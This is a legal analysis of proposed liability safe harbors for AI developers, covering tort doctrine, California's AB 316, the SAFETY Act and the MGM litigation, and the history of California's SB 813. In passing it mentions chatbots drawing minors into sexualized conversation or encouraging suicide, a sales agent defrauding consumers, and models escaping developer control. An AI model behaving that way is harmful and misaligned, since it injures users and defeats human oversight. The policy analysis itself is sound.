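# Liability safe harbors for AI developers that test and disclose

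## How tort law reaches AI developers and what a safe harbor changes

A liability safe harbor protects a party from some or all liability if the party meets stated conditions. Since 2025, American legislators have proposed several for AI developers. Depending on the bill, a developer would have to test its models, obtain a certificate from an outside body, or publish documents about how a model behaves. If it did, people injured by the model would lose some of their right to sue or would find it harder to win.

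The value of that exchange depends on what an injured person could do without it. In the United States, tort law mostly determines this. It is the set of rules under which people who are harmed can sue whoever is responsible. Judges made most of these rules while deciding cases, each state has its own version, and legislatures can change them by statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) stresses that tort law is broad and covers risky activities by default, so it applied to AI companies without anyone passing an AI law. California's general rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill".

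### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. To win, the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is usually easy to establish when someone suffers physical harm. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of such harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people at risk, whether or not they are customers. But courts recognize a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional injury only in limited circumstances. Two of Ramakrishnan's examples are a carelessly built sales agent that defrauds a consumer and a chatbot that draws a minor into sexualized conversation and causes severe distress. Ramakrishnan thinks neither case would qualify unless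 courts extend the doctrine. If there is no duty, the developer isn't liable for negligence and doesn't need a safe harbor from negligence claims.

Breach means failing to meet the standard of care, the level of care a court expects of the defendant. Courts have not yet settled what that level is for companies that train general-purpose models. They will look at precedent, expert opinion and industry practice. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they count a failure to follow industry safety standards heavily against a defendant. But a company that followed every regulation can still lose, because courts typically regard compliance as necessary but not sufficient. Most safe harbor proposals change that last rule by giving a specified kind of compliance a legal effect it would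 otherwise lack.

Causation is hard to prove because the plaintiff must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct led to the injury. Suppose a model gives advice that injures someone, and the plaintiff proves that the developer skipped a safety test a reasonable company would have run. The plaintiff must still show that the test would have made a difference, for instance that the developer would have held the model back or added a safeguard. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that the opacity of AI models makes this so hard to prove that developers should face strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

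Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that courts tend to require less proof of causation when the proof of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. If courts treat AI cases the same way, a safe harbor that makes carelessness harder to prove will also make causation harder to prove, even if its drafters meant to address only carelessness.

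Misuse by third parties also complicates liability. A criminal who uses a model to write a computer worm is one cause of the damage, and modern courts tend to excuse the developer if it could not have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many AI companies openly acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, which helps a plaintiff show that it was foreseeable. Publishing more warnings could therefore increase a company's risk of liability.

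The last element, damage, requires an actual loss. A reckless release that by luck hurts nobody gives no one a negligence claim.

### Product liability

In a product liability case, the court looks at the product more than at the seller's conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant sold the product commercially, that it had a manufacturing or design defect or lacked a proper warning, and that the defect caused the injury. Design and warning claims matter most for AI. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes the maker liable. Plaintiffs have alleged, for example, that the lack of an age check on a chatbot that children use is a design defect. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff challenges what the company told users, or failed to tell them, about the risks.

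Lawyers often call product liability strict because, in principle, a maker can be liable even if it took every care. Ramakrishnan finds the label only partly accurate. Under one common test for design defects, the jury weighs a design's risks against its usefulness, which in practice is close to a negligence test. A stricter test is based on what consumers legitimately expect. Some scholars still prefer the product framework for AI. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) sees great promise in it because courts can focus on defects in the product rather than the developer's often opaque practices.

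A developer with an excellent testing program may still have sold a defective product, so a safe harbor statute that only presumes the developer took reasonable care may leave part of a product liability claim standing.

Whether an AI model is a "product" remains unsettled. Courts have historically limited product liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and have treated software as a service or as a vehicle for ideas, which raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. Some courts have since departed from this approach. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a chatbot that speaks to users as a fictional character, a federal court in Florida held that the chatbot was a product for claims based on defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age verification. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court dismissed the parts of the claim based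 on what the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided the case.

Elsewhere, courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product, while a California trial court decided in 2023 that social media platforms are not, though it let the negligence claims against them continue. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to bring it into national law, according to K&L Gates in *AI Product Liability*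 (2026).

Even if American courts clearly applied product liability to AI, it would leave gaps, because it covers only harm from products that someone has sold or distributed. If a thief steals a model from a poorly secured server and uses it to hurt people, or if a model does damage while its developer is using it only internally, the victims have to rely on negligence. Ramakrishnan concludes that product liability can supplement negligence for AI but cannot replace it.

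### Developers, deployers and professional users

An injured person often has a choice of defendants, each of which owes its own duty of care. They can include the developer that built the model, a deployer that used it in its business, such as a hospital or an airline, and a professional who relied on its output, such as a doctor treating a patient. There can also be more than one developer. In *Garcia*, the court allowed product claims against Google as well, as the maker of a component, because the plaintiff alleged that Google's language model underlay the chatbot.

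Plaintiffs already sue deployers often. Patients have sued health insurers for using algorithms to deny their claims, and the law firm LCW, in *AB 316 Defendant in a Civil Lawsuit Cannot Shift Liability to AI*, warns employers that they may be liable when an AI tool discriminates against an applicant. A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would set some of the rules on who is liable by federal statute. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would let people sue developers for design defects and failures to warn. It would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The deployer may also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

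When several parties are at fault, a court can compare their shares of the fault, so a safe harbor for developers also affects people who gain nothing from it. Once the developer is out of the case, the plaintiff must seek compensation from the deployer or the professional. If neither was careless, the plaintiff bears the loss.

### California's AB 316

In California, a developer sued over harm allegedly caused by its AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system.

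The Legislature was mainly trying to preempt an argument. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), knew of no defendant who had won with it. The office cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds on fares for a funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

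Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read AB 316 as barring any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about causation or other people's fault. In September 2025 the Senate added a subdivision that preserves such evidence and every other defense. Plaintiffs must still prove each element of their claims. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because the bill created no new ground for suing anyone. The Legislature assumed that ordinary liability reaches AI developers and removed one defense.

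### Why a legislature would offer protection

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, so weakening it needs a justification. The main one is that a company that looks for dangers and finds one also creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use against it. Ramakrishnan expects this to discourage frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) from investigating and disclosing risks, and finds that especially disturbing because the public depends on these companies to discover them.

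The incentive can also distort decisions about release. If a developer lets anyone download a model and a criminal uses it in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, it could have logged the use. The more dangerous form of release therefore leaves less evidence, although a court hearing a negligence claim may also hold that choice against the developer.

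A legislature offers a safe harbor to encourage testing and disclosure that would otherwise be missing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argues that immunity removes a reason to act with care and forces injured people to absorb losses for which they are not responsible. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may let compliance with regulation shield a developer, but they advise caution because rules can fall behind the technology and companies can gain influence over the officials who write them. Ramakrishnan responds to the information problem differently, arguing for direct oversight of how developers investigate risks.

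### The forms of protection

How much the public gives up depends on the safe harbor's legal form. Immunity, the strongest form, defeats a claim even if the plaintiff can prove all four elements of negligence. AI bills attach conditions to immunity, so the parties instead argue over whether the developer met them, and a well-drafted statute specifies who has to prove that. A careless developer that met the conditions loses only if the statute makes an exception, for example for reckless conduct.

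An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the defendant raises and proves it. The outcome can be the same as under immunity, but with an affirmative defense the developer bears the risk of missing or doubtful evidence. If it cannot show that its certificate covered the model in question, the defense fails and the case continues, with the plaintiff still having to prove the claim. A careless developer with a certificate wins if the certificate alone is enough for the defense, but can lose if it must also show that it acted reasonably.

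Under a damages cap, the plaintiff still has to prove the whole case and a careless developer is still liable, but it pays no more than a statutory maximum. The cap changes nothing for injuries below that maximum. When losses exceed it, the victim bears the rest unless someone else pays. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the threat of damages cannot induce a company to guard properly against harms that would cost more than everything it owns. A cap lowers that limit to whatever figure the legislature picks.

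A rebuttable presumption is weaker still. The court assumes some fact in the developer's favor, such as reasonable care, until the plaintiff brings enough contrary evidence, so a careless developer can still lose. How much evidence is needed depends on the kind of presumption.

At the bottom is a rule that a certificate or a test result is relevant evidence but not conclusive. The jury hears about it and gives it whatever weight it deserves. The plaintiff has the same burden as before, and a careless developer loses if the jury finds the plaintiff's case more convincing. Since courts already consider compliance when they judge reasonable care, such a rule may add little beyond a guarantee that the jury sees the document. (How judges treat safety tests without any such rule is a subject of its own.)

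### Two kinds of presumption

American law has two kinds of rebuttable presumption, based on a distinction between two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

One kind of presumption shifts only the burden of production and disappears once the opponent introduces enough contrary evidence. It is the default in federal courts under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under section 604 of California's Evidence Code, the jury assumes the presumed fact until someone introduces evidence that would support a contrary finding, and then decides on the evidence alone. The threshold for rebutting the presumption is low. Under the Idaho Rules of Evidence, the opponent needs only enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that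 the fact is untrue; without it, the court must treat the fact as proved.

The other kind of presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, so it stays in effect even when the opposing party offers contrary evidence. Under section 606 of the California Evidence Code, the party it works against must prove that the presumed fact is false. The North Dakota courts chose this stronger effect for their general rule. California uses both kinds, and if a statute does not specify which applies, a court decides from the statute's purpose, according to the practice guide *Presumptions*. Some statutes also use the term "conclusive" presumption for one that no evidence can rebut. Lawyers do not regard this as a presumption. For a developer, it would amount to immunity on the point it covers.

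Both kinds of presumption add little in a negligence case, because the plaintiff already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury of it. A bare presumption that the developer took reasonable care therefore changes little formally, though it may influence how jurors see the case.

A presumption of reasonable care protects a developer more if the legislature requires unusually strong evidence to rebut it, or if courts would otherwise make the plaintiff's task easier. Ramakrishnan, for example, proposes that a plaintiff should reach the jury by showing that a model clearly malfunctioned, with no further proof of carelessness. A presumption of reasonable care could make that harder. The protection also depends on the wording. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a 2025 bill, SB 813, as creating a presumption "against liability" for certified AI models. This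 is broader than a presumption of reasonable care and could extend to product claims, where carelessness may not be the issue.

### Private suits and government enforcement

Governments can sue as well as injured people, usually under different laws. Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and many of these statutes also prohibit unfair practices. State attorneys general are the main enforcers.

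*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that the company had made unfounded claims of safety. The same day, four suits were filed in a San Francisco court on behalf of private individuals, over injuries that the plaintiffs attribute to OpenAI's products.

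A safe harbor that covers only personal injury claims would help OpenAI in the San Francisco cases but not in the cases brought by states. Legislatures can also do the reverse, giving developers a defense against the attorney general while leaving injured people free to sue. The Congressional Research Service points out that many consumer protection statutes let harmed consumers sue too. A developer that meets every condition of a safe harbor covering only tort claims may therefore still face a private suit for deceiving its customers about safety.

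## The SAFETY Act of 2002: certification in exchange for limited liability

Congress has already traded liability protection for safety review once, in counterterrorism. Under the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act (the SAFETY Act), a company can submit a security product or service to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS approval caps the company's liability after a terrorist attack, and a further approval can eliminate that liability. Congress passed the Act in November 2002 as part of the law that created DHS.

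After September 11, companies that might have sold bomb detectors or screening services faced risks far larger than their potential earnings. If a bomber got past a $100,000 scanner in a crowded stadium, the victims' claims could exceed everything the manufacturer owned. An insurer that cannot estimate such a risk may refuse to cover it, or charge so much that the scanner becomes too expensive to sell. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *DHS SAFETY Act key insights on compliance and application process* (2024), Congress wanted to keep the threat of liability from deterring companies with potentially life-saving technology. The firm includes cyberattacks among the risks the Act addresses.

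### Designation

The basic protection is designation as a "qualified anti-terrorism technology". The term covers equipment, services and software, and DHS has extended it to consulting and threat assessments.

The statute, printed in the U.S. Code as *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), lists seven criteria. DHS considers whether the technology has been used by the government or has otherwise proved useful, whether it is ready to deploy, and how effective it would be against terrorism. It reviews scientific studies of how much harm the technology could prevent. It also considers whether the seller faces extraordinarily large or unquantifiable liability, whether the technology would probably stay off the market without protection, and how much danger the public would then face.

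DHS's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) allow the department to weigh the criteria as it sees fit, add others, and approve a technology that fails one or more. A seller can therefore get protection for something it would have sold anyway.

Designation matters only after an act of terrorism, and only if someone had deployed the technology to defend against the attack or respond to it. Victims must bring their claims in federal court, which generally applies the tort law of the state where the attack happened. They cannot recover punitive damages or interest for the period before judgment. Plaintiffs without a physical injury cannot recover for noneconomic losses such as emotional distress, and each defendant pays only its own share of those losses. The court also reduces the award by whatever the plaintiff can collect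 from other sources, such as insurance or government benefits.

The most valuable protection is a cap on the seller's total liability for the attack, equal to the amount of liability insurance DHS requires the seller to carry for the technology. DHS sets that amount case by case, considering the seller's existing policies, comparable companies and past mass-casualty losses. It cannot require more insurance than the world market reasonably offers, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. These limits on required insurance also limit what victims can recover. If DHS required $50 million of coverage and victims proved losses of $400 million, the seller would owe at most $50 million.

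The cap applies even if the seller lets its insurance lapse. Under the DHS rules, the seller then risks losing the designation for future sales, but its liability for products already sold stays at the level DHS set. Victims could then face a seller that has no insurance and too little money to pay even the capped amount.

DHS also reads the Act as allowing suits only against the seller. Under its rules, victims cannot sue the stadium that bought the scanner or the company that supplied its parts. The department reasons that a customer who had to pay would demand reimbursement from the seller, which would defeat the purpose of the Act. The rule was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Litigation management*, but it is open to challenge. The statute requires the seller's insurance to protect suppliers and customers "to the extent of their potential liability", and that clause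 would have little effect if nobody could sue them. A court would now decide the question itself, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

### Certification and the government contractor defense

A seller with a designation can also obtain certification, which gives it the government contractor defense. Courts created this defense for companies that build equipment for the government. In the leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that state design-defect law sometimes does not apply when the government approved the design. The contractor has to show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

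The SAFETY Act replaces these conditions with a DHS review. The department examines the design and decides whether the technology will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. The government needn't have ordered the product or written its specifications, and the buyer can be a private company. Once DHS issues a certificate, a court must presume that the defense applies. DHS says the defense clearly bars both design defect and failure-to-warn claims.

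Under the statute, a plaintiff can rebut this presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when submitting information to DHS during the review. Proof that the product was badly designed is not enough. DHS's rules also require clear and convincing evidence of a deliberate intent to deceive. The department added this standard, which is not in the statute, after companies asked for a more definite test.

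In practice, certification gives a company immunity unless it lied to the reviewer. A company that designed its scanner carelessly but described it honestly keeps the protection. The exception, as worded, covers only information submitted during the review, so a company that learned of a serious flaw after certification and ignored it also keeps the protection. The exception is part of the contractor defense, so even a company that deceived DHS could argue that the separate cap on damages still applies.

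DHS maintains that Congress adopted the government contractor defense as it stood in 2002, so later court decisions cannot narrow it. National Law Review reports that the department justified this position in later guidance by citing sellers' need for certainty. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) noted that no court had yet tested the protections.

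### Technology still in testing

A prototype that works in the laboratory may need a trial in an airport to show whether it is effective. For such cases, DHS created a temporary award called the developmental testing and evaluation designation. It carries the same kinds of protection as an ordinary designation, including the cap on liability, but not the contractor defense.

DHS can restrict where and how the seller uses the technology, and can withdraw the award at any time if safety concerns arise. The award normally lasts no more than 36 months and covers only attacks during that period. By contrast, a seller with an ordinary designation keeps its protection for products sold during the term, even if the attack comes after the term ends.

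This is the part of the Act closest to a safe harbor for testing. The seller accepts close supervision in exchange for liability protection during a limited trial, when it knows least about how the product will behave.

### Application and review

An applicant must describe the technology, supply evidence that it works, and list the limits, exclusions and price of each of its insurance policies. An applicant for certification must also submit safety and hazard analyses. The applicant declares under penalty of perjury that the facts are accurate and complete to the best of its knowledge. Estimates, such as how many casualties the product might prevent, need only be reasonable and made in good faith. Six commenters on an earlier version of the rules complained about the burden, and some said that only large companies could manage it. DHS agreed that the burden was significant and promised a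 shorter form.

The department has 30 days to decide whether an application is complete and another 90 days to approve it, refuse it or ask for more information. It can extend the second period by 45 days without giving a reason. Unsuccessful applicants cannot appeal.

Reviewers may commission their own studies, but don't have to. They can rely on another agency's experience with the technology, on its similarity to one DHS has already approved, or on tests from a laboratory the applicant hired. Much of the evidence behind the government's decision may therefore come from the company seeking protection.

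DHS treats the entire application as confidential and resists public records requests for it. Companies had pressed for this because a hazard analysis contains trade secrets and could help an attacker. A court can still order disclosure, but once DHS has certified the product, a plaintiff could use the analysis mainly to show that the company deceived the department. The Act therefore reduces the legal risk of writing down what might go wrong, but it doesn't make the results public.

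Under the rules, an ordinary designation lasts five to eight years, and the seller can apply to renew it. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Extending Anti-Terrorism Protections Act of 2025* (2025), would let DHS extend protections temporarily.

Products change during those years, and DHS initially proposed that protection should end automatically if a seller made a significant change without approval. The American Bar Association's public contract law section and others objected that, after an attack, plaintiffs would look for a small alteration and argue that the protection had lapsed. DHS relented, and sellers need to report only changes that take the product outside the description in its designation. If the department does not respond within 60 days, the change counts as approved.

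### The program's record

DHS granted only six approvals in the program's first sixteen months, then sped up its reviews and granted 68 more in the next fourteen. FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009) puts the total at 240 by the end of 2008. HSToday reported that it had passed 1,000 when the program was about fifteen years old. DHS approved another 75 in 2025, according to the annual review reprinted in UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*.

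The 1,000 approvals, which HSToday takes as proof that the program encourages innovation, show that companies want the protection, but not how many of the technologies would not exist without it. The approvals for 2026 in DHS's *Approved Technologies* include a detector for anthrax in mailrooms, but also security fencing, active shooter drills and the security program at Raymond James Stadium in Tampa. The stadium program's "sellers" include the stadium's owner and the football team that plays there. A professional football stadium would very likely have security even if its operators had to accept ordinary liability.

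### The Las Vegas litigation

On October 1, 2017, a gunman on the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into the crowd at an outdoor concert, killing 58 people and wounding hundreds. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the concert grounds. Victims accused the company of inadequate security, and by the following summer more than 2,500 people had sued or threatened to.

In July 2018 MGM sued some of them first, seeking a declaration from federal courts that it could not be liable, rather than money. MGM had no SAFETY Act approval of its own, but the concert's security company, Contemporary Services Corporation, had DHS certification. In its complaint, MGM Resorts (2018) argued that every claim arising from the shooting involved the concert's security and could therefore cause a loss to the security company. If so, under the DHS rule, victims could sue only that company, and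 a court would have to dismiss any claim against MGM.

Under MGM's reading of the Act, the security company, which held a certificate, could have invoked the contractor defense, and most victims would have been able to recover only from the gunman's estate. Brian Finch, a lawyer interviewed for the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*, thought this reading was far too broad. Many of the victims' complaints were about the hotel, where the gunman had fired from his room, rather than the guards at the concert.

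MGM also had to show that the shooting was an act of terrorism. The statute requires an unlawful act that causes harm in the United States and involves weapons or other methods meant to cause mass injury or loss. The shooting plainly fits, since no political motive is required. But the definition covers an act "that the Secretary determines" meets those requirements, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had not made that determination. Pashkoff (2018), in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*, asked whether the department would agree with MGM. MGM contended that no formal decision was necessary and that a court could apply the definition itself. That position is difficult to reconcile with the text, and the DHS rules reserve the declaration for the Secretary personally.

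No judge resolved either question. MGM agreed in October 2019 to pay up to $800 million, and a Nevada judge approved the settlement a year later. Insurers paid $751 million of it and MGM paid $49 million, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). MGM admitted no liability and dropped its suits against the victims. According to JD Supra, there was no other known case in which a company had raised SAFETY Act certification as a defense.

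When the MGM suits ended, almost eighteen years after Congress passed the Act, no court had ruled on its main protections. The settlement is weak evidence of their strength. MGM's argument may have lowered the payment, but it still slightly exceeded the insurance that Security Magazine reported the company had available, which is more than one would expect from a defendant confident of immunity.

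### The Act as a model for AI

Some AI products, such as software that spots weapons in luggage, could already qualify for designation. A general-purpose chatbot would have much more trouble, because the statute covers technology designed, adapted or procured "for the specific purpose" of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm.

A filter that stops a chatbot from helping with weapons would come closer. If an outside vendor sold the filter and DHS designated it, an AI company that used it could try MGM's argument after a terrorist attack planned with the chatbot's help. The company would argue that it was the vendor's customer and that victims could sue only the vendor. A court might well reject this, but a legislature copying the Act should specify whether approving one safeguard protects the company that installs it.

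The Act limits liability only if the Secretary finds that an attack was terrorism, so few people lose rights under it. Most of the injuries people now sue AI companies over, such as a chatbot's effect on a troubled teenager, have nothing to do with terrorism. Extending the Act to AI developers in general would therefore do little for them if the terrorism condition stayed. Dropping the condition to cover these injuries would take rights from far more people.

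The original justification also applies poorly to AI. Congress protected sellers because their products defend the public against someone else's violence, and it feared that the products would otherwise stay off the market. An AI model can itself be the source of the danger, and AI companies release models without any such protection. If liability discourages testing and candor, a legislature has a reason to protect those activities, but not to protect a company merely for releasing a model.

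The Act encourages candor, because a seller that reports a hazard to DHS and still wins certification is better protected from liability than one that conceals it. This is the reverse of the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan. The Act is weaker after certification. A developer often learns how people misuse a model only after they have it, and under a copy of the SAFETY Act it could ignore reports of misuse without losing the presumption. An AI version would need to require developers to keep monitoring and reporting, and to remove protection from those that don't.

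The review would be harder too. DHS can ask whether a fence or a scanner is safe for its intended use, but a general-purpose model has many uses its developer never planned. A term of five to eight years would outlast most models, and after each update it would be unclear whether the approval still applied. Automatic approval after 60 days without a response from DHS would be risky if an update had given the model a dangerous new ability. But the caseload should be manageable, since there are few frontier developers and DHS already handles dozens of approvals a year. Having a government office decide also avoids a problem with private certifiers, such as those in California's SB 813, who may depend on fees from the companies they assess.

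Compulsory insurance is the feature most worth copying, because liability does little for victims if the company cannot pay. But the Act ties the liability cap to the amount of coverage insurers will sell at a tolerable price. That amount could be small compared with the damage when insurers have little experience of a risk, as with catastrophic harm from AI. The Act has no compensation pool to cover the difference, so victims would bear any losses that their own insurance and public benefits did not cover.

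## California's SB 813: from certification defense to a rule of evidence

California's Senate Bill 813 originally offered developers liability protection in exchange for certification, as the SAFETY Act does, but private organizations would have issued the certificates. A developer with a certified model could have defeated most injury suits. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 offers much less protection. The state will recognize qualified AI assessors, and a developer that undergoes an audit may have additional evidence to present to a jury.

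State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, then replaced the text with the AI proposal on March 26. In the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification first provides a complete defense, then creates a presumption, and then has no legal effect. The final text makes an audit relevant evidence.

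### How private certification would have worked

Under the March 2025 text, any organization could apply to the state attorney general to become a "multistakeholder regulatory organization", or MRO. Senator Jerry McNerney's office described MROs as independent nonprofit panels, but the bill did not limit the role to nonprofits.

Each applicant had to submit a plan explaining how the MRO would audit AI models and the applications built on them, how developers would report risks and incidents to it, and how large an update could be before a model needed a new certificate. The plan also had to address specific severe risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; "malign persuasion"; and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. Other parts of the plan covered whistleblowers at certified companies and developers that stopped complying after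 certification.

The attorney general would have judged the applicant's staff, methods and independence from the AI industry, and decided whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The bill left "acceptable" undefined, so each MRO would have proposed its own standard and then applied it. The attorney general could have rejected a plan but not modified it.

A designation would last three years, during which the MRO would certify models and applications and decertify any that no longer met its requirements. The attorney general could revoke the designation if the MRO systematically ignored its plan, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if something it had certified caused "a significant harm".

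This improved on the SAFETY Act in two ways. Developers would have had to keep reporting problems after certification, and a certificate could expire when a model changed. But the state would have checked only the certifier and relied on it to examine the model.

### The affirmative defense

A proposed section 8898.4 of the Government Code would have made certification by an MRO "an affirmative defense to liability" in suits for personal injury or property damage caused by AI. The model or application had to be certified "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries", and the only exception was for "claims of intentional misconduct by the defendant". The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

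A defendant needed only the certificate, not proof that it had acted reasonably, so a careless or even reckless company could win. The text did not limit the defense to developers, so a hospital or taxi company that used a certified model could also have raised it.

The defense also depended, oddly, on the date of the injury rather than the date of the careless act. A developer could have released a model without proper testing, obtained a certificate a month later, and had a defense against every later injury while the certificate was valid. If the certificate expired the day before someone was hurt, the developer lost the defense for that injury, even if the model had not changed.

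*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for an April 29 hearing, describes the protection as "near total immunity" and illustrates it with a self-driving car. In its example, a developer obtains a certificate for its driving software and sells the software to a company that runs a fleet. The fleet company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family cannot hold either company liable. The MRO may lose its designation, but that does not compensate anyone.

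The example is a fair reading of the text. The family might have argued that knowingly sending out a dangerous car was intentional misconduct, a term the bill did not define. But the family would have had to win that argument before anyone considered whether the company had been careless, and the committee considered intent extremely hard to prove.

The committee also worried that the defense, though meant to encourage testing, could discourage it among deployers. A fleet operator that investigated its certified software and found a defect might create evidence of intent, while one that never looked would avoid that risk. The committee applied the same reasoning to companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. If a certified chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the defense could have blocked the family's suit even if another statute gave them the right to sue.

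A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity gave a more extreme example, in which an armed AI drone accidentally shoots down an airliner. The coalition pointed out that the developer would keep its defense even if the MRO had already begun to decertify it or the attorney general had taken steps to remove the MRO, as long as neither process had finished.

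### Who pays the certifier

The bill provided no public money for MROs, and a later amendment referred to their "revenues streaming from certification services". Developers would probably have paid the MROs that decided whether they deserved protection.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted a race to the bottom as MROs competed for clients. If one MRO had required six months of testing and another two weeks, both certificates would have provided the same defense, so a developer interested only in the defense would have chosen the one with the shorter test. The main check on this was an annual audit that each MRO would have performed on its own board, resources and funding.

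Losing its designation would have been a serious penalty for an MRO, so it had some reason to be strict. But revocation was optional, and it might have been awkward to use because the bill did not specify what would happen to the MRO's other clients. If their certificates lost their effect, an attorney general who punished one lax certifier would also have left developers that had done nothing wrong without protection.

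Fathom, the bill's sponsor (in California, the outside group that promotes a bill alongside its author), told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to serve as certifiers. The CITED coalition doubted that any organization in the United States besides Fathom could meet the requirements, and noted that the attorney general apparently had to designate at least one applicant, even if none qualified.

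Fathom was therefore promoting a legal protection that it might later have been paid to grant. This doesn't refute its arguments, but it made the conflict of interest rules more important, and the March text left those rules almost entirely to the MROs. Even if Fathom had been the only MRO, with no rival to undercut its standards, it would have depended on fees from a few frontier developers, any of which could have stopped paying.

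### The arguments over the bill

The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defense was unnecessary because a developer that followed an MRO's good standards could already tell a court that it had met its duty of care. The group also argued that injured people should not lose their rights because an MRO set poor standards. The CITED coalition preferred that the state regulate AI developers directly, as it does the makers of other dangerous products.

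Industry groups also opposed the bill, although their members stood to gain from the defense. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted California to use established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were vague. Both groups thought that MROs would exclude people with practical experience in the industry.

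In support of the bill, a group of academics and civil society experts wrote that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to keep up, while independent experts could keep revising their standards and still answer to the government. The bill's findings added that lower litigation risk would encourage investment and that legal protection would reward companies for taking more care than the law requires. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary approach but cautioned lawmakers against deciding too early who should judge a company's good faith.

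Fathom later compared MROs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules. The comparison supports private standard-setting better than it supports the MRO model, because the board does not audit companies or charge for approving their accounts. An MRO would have written the standard, applied it and presumably charged for certification.

The need for flexible standards also doesn't explain why passing them should defeat a lawsuit. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward. Supporters would answer that a voluntary system needs a stronger incentive, since developers pay for the audit and risk an unfavorable finding. Nobody had evidence of how many developers would volunteer with or without the legal defense.

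### The presumption, and when it disappeared

McNerney accepted the committee's amendments, and the committee approved the bill 10–0, with three members not voting. The new text, which appeared on May 1, 2025, replaced the defense with "a rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care" if the model was certified by an MRO when the injury happened. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

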